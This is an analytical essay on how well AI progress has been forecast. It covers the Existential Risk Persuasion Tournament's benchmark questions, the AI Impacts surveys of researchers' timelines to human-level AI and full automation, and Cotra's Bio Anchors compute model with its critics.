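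The tournament's full report lists 80 experts among the 169 participants, which leaves 89 superforecasters. The institute's online summary, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reverses these two numbers. Only 32 of the 80 experts specialized in AI. The others worked on pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change or risks to humanity in general. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the "domain experts" on an AI question were a small group. They also may not have been typical AI researchers. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement takes a strong interest in AI risk.

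Minerva appeared while participants were working on their first forecasts. The superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above Minerva's existing score, so many of them had probably not heard of it. The experts' initial forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they knew about Minerva. By the final round the superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially, and one participant cited the first year of Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. Another participant did not answer the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before it became public.

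In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Four of them were about what AI systems could do. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long passages of text, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best secondary school students.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
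|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

For the three benchmarks, the probability is presumably that of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the results were at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, which is unremarkable, and at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' forecasts. All six are above the median, but none is as extreme as the MATH and MMLU results were for Hypermind's forecasters in 2022.

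The Olympiad gold surprised both groups much more. A MATH problem needs only a correct final answer, whereas Olympiad contestants must write out full proofs, so a good score on MATH did not guarantee success at the Olympiad. Metaculus users made a similar mistake by revising too little. After Minerva, their forecast for an AI winning Olympiad gold moved from about ten years away to about seven, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard three years later.

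### What a factor of 3.7 is worth

The Olympiad result makes it easy to compare the two groups, because an AI system either reaches gold by a certain date or doesn't. The experts had considered this about 3.7 times as probable as the superforecasters had (8.6% against 2.3%). By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, the result multiplies the odds in favour of the experts' forecast by 3.7. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally credible should now be about 79% confident in the experts'. Someone who had favoured the superforecasters by four to one, because of their record, should now consider the two about equally credible.

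The experts' forecast was still poor. They put the chance of no gold medal at more than 91%. A forecaster who said 50% would have given the actual outcome 5.8 times the probability the experts did, a larger ratio than the one between the experts and the superforecasters. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible, the experts' Brier score on the question was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95.

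The comparison was also lopsided from the start, because if no system had reached gold by then, the result would have favoured the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.07 (97.7/91.4). People who give unlikely events somewhat higher probabilities than others will lose a little on most questions and gain a lot on a few. It takes many questions to tell whether they are better forecasters or just more inclined to expect unusual events.

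The four results favour the experts on AI, but by much less than the factor of about 65 that comes from multiplying the four ratios together. Multiplying them assumes that the outcomes are independent, and these, like the outcomes of most questions about AI, aren't. The ratios for the three benchmarks are also only approximate, because a proper comparison would use the probability of the exact score.

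### Accuracy beyond AI

The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

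Since the experts did better on AI, they must have done worse on other subjects, probably including climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The two fields had largely different experts, so this may be a coincidence. Still, we can't tell from the AI results alone whether the experts understood AI better or just expected more progress.

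Individual forecasters beat neither trend extrapolation nor an algorithm that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

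On MATH, neither algorithm would have helped much in the first two years. Assuming no change would have given a forecast of 6.9% for June 2022, even further from the result than Hypermind's, and there was hardly any trend to extend in 2021. There was a trend by 2022, but Steinhardt's straight-line extrapolation overshot the next year's result by 15 points. His own forecast came close only because he guessed how much progress would slow down.

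The tournament did not show whose forecasts of long-term risk to believe. The median expert had put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

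A likely reason is that people who disagreed about the distant future mostly agreed about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most concerned about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If two people expect the same things by 2025 and disagree only about 2100, events up to 2025 can't show which of them is right.

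The groups disagree more sharply on some questions that resolve in 2030. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. The result will favour the experts' forecast by a factor of nine if he does, but the superforecasters' by a factor of less than 1.1 if he doesn't.

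## Surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Only 32 of the experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament specialized in AI. AI Impacts collected forecasts from many more AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Its respondents didn't debate each other or revise their answers, and they weren't paid for accuracy. But the questions were nearly identical each time, so the surveys show how researchers' expectations changed as language models improved.

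In 2016, AI Impacts and several academic partners surveyed people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and received 352 responses. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 recent authors at the same conferences. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, 738 of them (17%) replied. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), conducted in October 2023, AI Impacts added four publication venues, offered each participant $50 and wrote to 20,066 people. It received 2,778 responses, or 15% of those with working addresses.

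Each respondent saw only a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable forecasts of HLMI, which requires machines to surpass human workers at "every task". Another 774 forecast what AI Impacts calls "full automation of labor" (FAOL). They read that an occupation is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and estimated when this would be true of all occupations. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, not what employers would adopt. About 250 people forecast each of 39 narrower tasks.

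### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve, either by naming years for set probabilities or by giving probabilities for set dates. For HLMI, the set dates were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The other questions used 50 years instead of 40, a discrepancy introduced by mistake in an earlier survey and kept for consistency.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points. Gamma distributions are often used for waiting times, and they start at zero and have a long tail to the right. Two numbers determine the curve, and the researchers chose the pair that minimized the squared gaps between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. Among people who named years in 2023, the median answers for HLMI were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve can pass close to all three points.

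Next, the team averaged the curves. If F<sub>i</sub>(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI within t years, the combined forecast for N respondents is

F(t) = (F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>N</sub>(t)) / N,

and the headline date is the year in which F reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves would not work. Some people answered "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years, and as a result the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

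Adamczewski (2024) tested how much these choices matter in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* A curve with two adjustable numbers often can't pass through three points. For example, one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor, but replacing them with curves that matched every answer exactly made little difference to the combined forecast. Taking the median of the curves instead of their mean mattered more. The median put the lower probabilities at later dates and the higher ones at earlier dates, which made researchers as a group look more certain. Adamczewski had no firm view on whether the median or the mean was better.

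### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance hardly moved. AI Impacts correctly reported at the time that the timeline had become about eight years shorter, since the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37. But six years passed between the surveys, so the wait would have fallen by six years even if the expected date had not changed.

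Over the next 14 months the date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Grace and colleagues tested this change only among people who named years, and found it statistically significant. The wider choice of venues does not explain the change, since respondents from the new and old venues gave HLMI dates only about three months apart. The wording of the question does not explain it either. People asked for probabilities usually give later dates than people asked for years, but in 2023 even they put HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022.

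The FAOL revision was larger but is harder to interpret. The date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, for no obvious reason, then 48 years earlier in 2023, which put it 22 years earlier than in 2016. Only 97 people answered the question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so chance may account for some of the swing.

The 10% dates changed much less. In 2016 researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and in 2023 they gave it the same chance by 2027. Researchers had mainly changed their view of the later decades, and still did not think HLMI was especially likely in the next few years.

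*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts collected in 2019 from 296 researchers who had presented at the same two conferences. The survey used a different definition of HLMI from the 2016 survey, so AI Impacts considers much of its data not directly comparable. Markus Anderljung replied in the forum discussion *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) that people who had also taken the 2016 survey had received the original question again.

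### Why the distant dates moved more

Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 32 of the narrower tasks in both 2022 and 2023. The 50% dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. This looks inconsistent with the 13-year revision for HLMI and the 48-year revision for FAOL.

Much of the inconsistency disappears if we compare the waits instead of the dates. The expected wait fell by about a third for both HLMI (from 37 years to 24) and FAOL (from 142 years to 93). Researchers expected most of the narrower tasks within ten years. If they expected a task in seven years in mid-2022, and its date then moved one year earlier, the remaining wait in October 2023 would have been a little under five years, also about a third shorter. The figures are therefore compatible with researchers simply deciding that everything would take about a third less time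 than they had thought.

The combined FAOL curve is also so flat that a small change in probability moves its 50% date by decades. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the 2023 results, the curve reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. It rises by about half a percentage point a year between 2051 and 2110, and far more slowly after that. By rough interpolation, a 48-year shift in the 50% date corresponds to a change of less than ten percentage points in the probability of FAOL by a given year. The HLMI curve climbs from 20% to 50% in 16 years, so the same change in probability moves its 50% date much less.

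Forecasts for some of the narrower tasks also couldn't move as far, since a task that researchers expect in three years can't move 13 years earlier. The team kept every task from 2016 on the list, even those AI had arguably already done, and asked how many years away each one was.

Changes in the forecasts for individual tasks also varied widely around the one-year average. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait for an AI-written bestseller fell by more than half, putting the date at about 2030, and the date for fully automating the job of AI researcher moved 25 years earlier. Among people who named years, forecasts for seven of the 32 tasks showed a statistically significant change, always to an earlier date. Five of the seven were language tasks, such as transcribing speech in a noisy room and answering questions that have no settled answer. Most of the tasks whose forecasts moved later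 involved games or robots. Researchers seem to have responded to what language models had done, not just to general excitement about AI.

### The milestones and what happened

The dates for the narrower tasks, seven of which are in the table, can be checked sooner than those for HLMI. The 2016 dates come from the combined forecasts in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Asterisk gives an earlier date for the school essay, 2023, which appears to be the median answer of the people who named years. By October 2023, researchers gave each of the seven tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years.

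| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 | Change in date, 2022 to 2023 | First achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | Earlier | By February 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay that would get high marks | 2026 | Later | November 2022 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Earlier | November 2025 |
| Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | Earlier | Hard to judge |
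| Outplay the best humans on new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Later | Not by February 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2022 | Later | Not by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Later | Not by February 2023 |

The largest forecasting error was for the Putnam, a contest for university students in North America. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, 25 years earlier than the 2016 survey had forecast. The best student had scored 90. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached StarCraft's top league in 2019, but it received data about the units directly from the game's software, and the milestone's wording allows only what a player would see on the screen. For the bestseller milestone, the text only has to be good enough for the list, and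 people can disagree about that indefinitely.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged whether AI could do each of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey. The survey counts a task as feasible up to a year before a laboratory accomplishes it, so Levermore treated anything a laboratory had publicly done by February 2023 as feasible a year earlier, five and a half years after the survey. By this standard, AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15 because many judgements were debatable. The researchers' probabilities implied that about 9 would be achieved.

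The total was therefore almost exactly right, and the Brier score was 0.19. To test whether the researchers had been too cautious or too bold, Levermore multiplied every forecast waiting time by 1.5, and then tried dividing by 1.5 instead. Both changes worsened the score, to 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave a score of 0.31, so the researchers also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

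The score is less impressive beside the 0.21 that someone would have scored by giving every task the same 31% chance, the share that actually happened. No one could have known that share in advance, but the comparison suggests that the researchers were much better at estimating the overall pace of progress than at predicting which tasks AI would achieve. Their errors partly cancelled out. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and computer code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

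The method has weaknesses, some of which made the researchers look less accurate than they were. Levermore had only their 10%, 50% and 90% dates, and did not estimate probabilities between them. If a researcher gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore used 10% as the forecast for five and a half years. Laboratories may also have achieved some tasks without announcing it. Levermore scored only the answers of people who had named years, because the others had given probabilities for fixed dates, none of which had arrived.

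The 2022 forecasts for writing tasks were worse, although researchers made them six years closer to the event. ChatGPT came out less than four months after the survey closed. By AI Impacts' definition of "feasible", a good school essay was therefore already feasible when respondents estimated how many years away it was. Respondents in 2023 still put it in the future, and it was one of the 11 tasks whose forecast date moved later from 2022, even though millions of people had used ChatGPT by then.

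Respondents who thought AI could already write the essay could only say so by answering "zero years", and the team then combined their answers with those of people who set a higher standard for a good essay. The combined date therefore doesn't show that researchers hadn't noticed ChatGPT. The same problem affects comparisons with 2016. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of 18 tasks had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. Any new forecast has to be later if a task's 2016 date has passed without success, and even if AI has already done the task, the combined date can't fall before the survey. The number of dates that moved later is thus a poor measure of whether researchers had become more pessimistic.

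### One event, two dates

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and possibly earlier, since some tasks don't belong to any occupation. But the forecasts put FAOL later. In 2023 its 50% date was 69 years after HLMI's, and the gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

The difference is just as clear in the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated, so it does not come from the curve fitting. Among people who named years, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Among people who supplied probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

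Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This assumption could make HLMI look somewhat closer, but it could explain the whole 69-year gap only if researchers thought a long collapse of science was very likely.

The other difference seems a more promising explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for it, so they had a particularly difficult job in mind when they reached FAOL. People who got the HLMI question had no such preparation, and may have read "every task" as something like "most of the tasks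 I can think of". The jobs respondents named give this explanation some support. The most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many researchers were apparently thinking of work like their own.

The combined forecasts from 2023 also contradict each other on specific jobs and tasks. They put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers, and the solution of a famous unsolved mathematical problem, later than HLMI, even though HLMI covers "every task", including these three. Researchers seem to give later dates when they picture a specific difficult job than when they consider human work in general.

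Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and extended that rate of progress into the future. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This doesn't show that the HLMI date is better, because respondents were again judging "human level" in general terms, and an area such as image recognition can reach that level long before machines can do a whole job.

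Question order can't account for every effect of wording. Asking respondents for years instead of probabilities halves the expected wait for HLMI, even though the definition is the same. The effect is less regular for narrower tasks. Levermore compared ten of them in the 2016 data and found that asking for probabilities gave later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two.

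Adamczewski suggests treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combining the answers with equal weight. With the median curve, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. One reason to do this is that people who cite the survey usually ignore FAOL. Of seven academic works that reported either date, six gave only HLMI and the seventh gave both. A single figure would at least stop readers from choosing the date they prefer.

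But researchers don't generally agree on 2073. One large group considered FAOL almost certain by 2100, while another considered it almost impossible by then. Even in the combined data, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. Adamczewski recommends reporting this spread and at least two points on the curve, which is more informative than giving any single year.

The result casts doubt on "human level" as a survey target. Two descriptions of nearly the same achievement produced dates 69 years apart, so most researchers probably have no settled date in mind and work one out when they read the question, influenced by the examples they are shown. A change between surveys is more trustworthy than the date from either one, because the wording was the same each time and presumably had the same effect. So the surveys are good evidence that between 2022 and 2023 researchers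 came to expect human-level AI sooner, but weak evidence that they expected it in 2047.

### Who answered and who did not

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 responded. The results would be biased if the other 85% held different views. Grace and colleagues say this response rate is normal for such a large survey of specialists. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace published in October 2025, compares it with the 4% response rate of another recent survey of AI researchers.

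A normal response rate can still produce a biased sample, so the team also used public information to compare 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations responded 69% as often as average. Most of these traits had no statistically significant connection with the date people gave for HLMI.

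The exception was the region where researchers had been undergraduates. Those who had studied in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up 39% of the respondents whose region is known, and would have made up about 46% if all regions had responded equally. Correcting for this would make the average date less than a year earlier, which is far less than the effect of the wording.

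Public records don't show people's opinions about AI, which could also have affected who took part. The team tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey in 2023, 492 left without answering anything. Anderljung had raised a related concern in *2022 AI expert survey results*, because the 2022 survey displayed the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about advanced AI. AI Impacts replied in the *FAQ* that it had tried several combinations of logos that year, all with similar response rates of 8 to 9% before reminders. It acknowledged that this was not a careful experiment, since it was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

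Some questions had few answers because they were randomly assigned to only some respondents, not because many people skipped them, as critics also claimed. In 2023 people answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only 73% finished in 2022, which matters because the 13-year revision is measured from the 2022 result.

Most of the *FAQ* is about the survey's estimates of the risk of human extinction, which critics suspected were too high because worried people were more likely to respond. The strongest evidence against this is that researchers who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Grace and colleagues found a higher median, 9%, among those who had thought about the question a lot, but the overall figure does not depend on them. These medians don't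 show whether the forecasts of when HLMI would arrive were biased. The best evidence on the forecasts is that only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the timing, so enthusiasts can't have dominated the sample, but this also means that most of the forecasts came from people who had not studied the question closely.

AI Impacts itself lists the forecasts' inconsistency as a serious limitation and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. Researchers' answers differ so much that most must be far from the truth, although the average of many poor guesses can still be fairly good. The *FAQ* defends collecting the forecasts because governments have to make decisions about AI anyway, and would otherwise rely on the unstated guesses of a few people.

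AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025 the *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon", and they were not among the recent posts on AI Impacts' blog in January 2026. The published series therefore ends in October 2023, before the first reasoning models. Newer forecasts exist, including those the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. But they come from different people answering different questions, and after the experience with HLMI and FAOL, it would be unwise to read a difference between two such surveys as a change of mind.

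## The human brain as a measure of the computing power needed

The AI Impacts surveys collected researchers' guesses, but in 2020 Cotra tried to calculate a date. Her draft report, which forecasters usually call "Bio Anchors", treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a comparably capable machine, projected how much developers could afford each year, and looked for the year when that would be enough.

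The forecast is for transformative AI, which Cotra defines as software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Growth in the world economy sped up about tenfold between 1700 and 1850, so Cotra's definition requires another tenfold acceleration. If everyone used such software wherever it was profitable, the economy would grow by 20 to 30% a year and more than double within four years. In a 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander supposed that such software would probably have to be about as smart as people, but the definition doesn't require it.

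Cotra modelled only one route to transformative AI, training a single very large model with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI calls this an unusually brute-force approach and suggests treating the resulting estimate as a soft upper bound, since researchers may find a method that needs less computing power.

### Six estimates of the requirement

Estimates of the brain's speed range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second. Cotra also had to decide what counts as the brain's training, and she considered several answers.

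The simplest estimate is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, this comes to about 10²⁴ operations, within a factor of ten of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cotra thought this was far too low, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because a system the size of AlphaStar would already have had a good chance of being transformative if so little computation were enough. She settled on a median of 10²⁸ operations.

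At the other extreme, evolution might count as the training, since it was an enormous search that eventually produced the human brain. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time since the first neurons, and that on average each had the computing power of a nematode worm. Over that whole period, this gives about 10⁴¹ operations.

Three of the estimates, which together carry most of the weight, use only the brain's speed. They assume that the machine performs about as many operations as a brain in each "subjective second", the time it needs to process what a person takes in during one second. For text, that is three or four words. The typical proportions of existing neural networks then determine how many adjustable numbers the machine has, and scaling laws determine how many examples it needs. The training computation is

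operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples.

The middle term, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is the hardest to estimate. It is roughly how much experience a system needs before one can tell whether a small change to it has improved or worsened its performance. A program that predicts the next word gets feedback after about a second, while one that learns to run a business might wait months. Cotra used three ranges: up to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years.

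The last estimate assumes the machine has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. It also assumes a horizon of years, because natural selection provides feedback so rarely.

| Reference point | Weight | Median requirement, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-like network, short horizon | 15% | 10³² |
| Human genome | 10% | 10³³ |
| Brain-like network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
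| Brain-like network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of these estimates are much too low. Her overall median was about 10³⁵ operations, about a trillion times as many as GPT-3 had needed.

### When developers could afford it

Developers can get more out of a training run by spending more money, buying cheaper computation or using better algorithms. In a later report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson multiplies the three together:

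effective compute = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

Epoch AI measures the first term by the computation saved. If a new method reaches a given level of capability with a third of the computation, a run using it has three times the effective compute of an equally large run using the old method.

Cotra expected training runs to grow very quickly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. From then on, she assumed that spending would double every two years, the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. Each trend had a ceiling. Spending, for example, could not exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Until they reached their ceilings, the three trends together would multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year (1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32).

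The chance that developers can afford transformative AI by year t is then a weighted sum,

P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + … + w₆P₆(t),

where wᵢ is the weight of a reference point and Pᵢ(t) is the chance that the effective compute of year t is enough if that reference point is the right one. The model gave 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. In the note that accompanied the draft, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

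### The 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2040. She had raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and her probability for 2030 was now 15%, about twice the model's. The change for 2036 roughly triples the odds, so she treated what she had learned since 2020 as about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. She wrote that the change came mostly from further thought and conversation, and less from events.

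Her most important reason was that she now required less of the AI system. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon develop the remaining capabilities. If AI systems made the field work ten times faster, for example, it could develop an AI scientist in one year instead of ten.

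The lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. Cotra had thought that a transformative system would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, which would involve training over long horizons. She now thought the first such systems could be transformative without this ability, since code is plentiful and gives quick feedback. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that developers could build one simply by scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain.

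Cotra's other reasons included that growing investment and help from AI systems might speed up research, that language models had continued to improve with scale, and that scores on some benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, had risen faster than forecasters expected. She had also underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a factor of ten equals only about two and a half years of growth.

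Cotra changed the target as well as her expectations, so the ten-year revision doesn't measure how much faster she thought AI was progressing. The change of target presumably accounts for a good part of the revision.

### The growth rate

By early 2026 most forecasts of AGI fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander asks why Cotra's model produced a date that looked about twenty years too late when its premises were mostly sound. His answer draws on John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's to include the effect of AI systems on AI research.

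According to Epoch AI's measurements, which Crox used, effective compute had been growing about 10.7-fold a year, with physical computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming 3.0 times as efficient. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year.

The effect on the date is easy to calculate if growth is constant. The number of years needed is

T = log(C / E) / log(g),

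where C is the requirement, E is the effective compute available at the start and g is the yearly growth factor. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020, these are 2042 and 2032. This is only an illustration, because the growth rates in Cotra's model change over time.

The 3.6 figure for expected growth is doubtful. The same essay also gives 3.6 as the measured growth of physical computation alone, so the figure may be a mistake, or it may describe the rapid expansion Cotra expected before 2025. Her later rates multiply to about 2.5, roughly the growth in Davidson's original model. At 2.5-fold growth, the gap takes 30 years to close, which fits the published median of 2052 much better. If 2.5 is right, the forecasters' error was larger than Alexander's comparison suggests.

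Algorithms were the largest part of the discrepancy. Cotra had assumed that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured improvement was 200% a year. She had acknowledged, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers and found that the best model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a famous classifier from 2012, to match its performance. The computation required had halved about every 16 months.

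Cotra used a slower rate than the study's halving time of 16 months. She reasoned that many researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. This adjustment made her forecast worse, but it was the smaller part of the mistake. The study's own rate, equivalent to growth of only 1.7-fold a year, would also have been far too low.

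Alexander attributes the difference to the difficulty of the task. He says researchers had already found most of the easy ways to reach AlexNet's level with less computing, while many remained for the most advanced systems. Later research found that measured rates of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold for this reason. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, in which the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. The estimates agree well, but they are averages over past models and may not hold for future ones.

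Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had identified part of the problem about two years after the report. He expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, and he pointed out that her model should have used probability distributions for such rates instead of single values. If Cotra had considered growth of 2.5-, 5- and 10-fold a year equally likely, the same twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 30, 17 or 12 years, and a date in the early 2030s would have looked much less remarkable.

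### Did the anchors matter?

The report's best-known critics were more concerned with the anchors and the method than with the growth rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not believe that biological quantities could determine how much computation a machine needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had earlier used a similar method to predict human-level machines by 2010. He based his forecast on the brain's computing power and did not allow for training, which takes much more computation than running the machines.

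Yudkowsky also expected a new kind of method to make the calculation irrelevant. Engineers couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and that change didn't come from a steady percentage improvement in some existing machine. He argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s. Existing methods might succeed sooner than Cotra thought, and if they were going to take thirty years, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them.

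Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that the model merely restated the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If prices fall for long enough, developers can afford any computing requirement, however large. He added that the forecast of algorithmic progress depended on a single paper about image classifiers.

Alexander replies that the anchors hardly affected the result because the very high and very low ones cancel out. He says a model that kept only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, would give almost the same date. He also sees no shift in methods since 2020 as large as the one Yudkowsky expected. But he thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, and Nostalgebraist was right to suspect that such an elaborate model might depend on one or two rough guesses.

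The formula for T partly supports this defence. If the requirement is too high by a factor of k, the date is too late by log(k) / log(g) years, whereas an error in g changes the length of the whole wait. With the median requirement, replacing 2.5-fold growth with 10.7-fold brings the date forward by about 18 years. The choice between a short and a long horizon changes the requirement by five orders of magnitude, which moves the date by about 13 years at the slower rate and 5 at the faster. The anchors therefore mattered less than the growth rate, but 13 years is still a large difference, and it fell to 5 only because growth turned out to be so fast.

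Crox's recalculation also gives less support to Alexander's account than it first appears to. Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. But the new growth rates alone only moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also cut the computing requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³², because he estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. About half of the revision therefore came from changing the computing requirement, which the anchors were supposed to supply.

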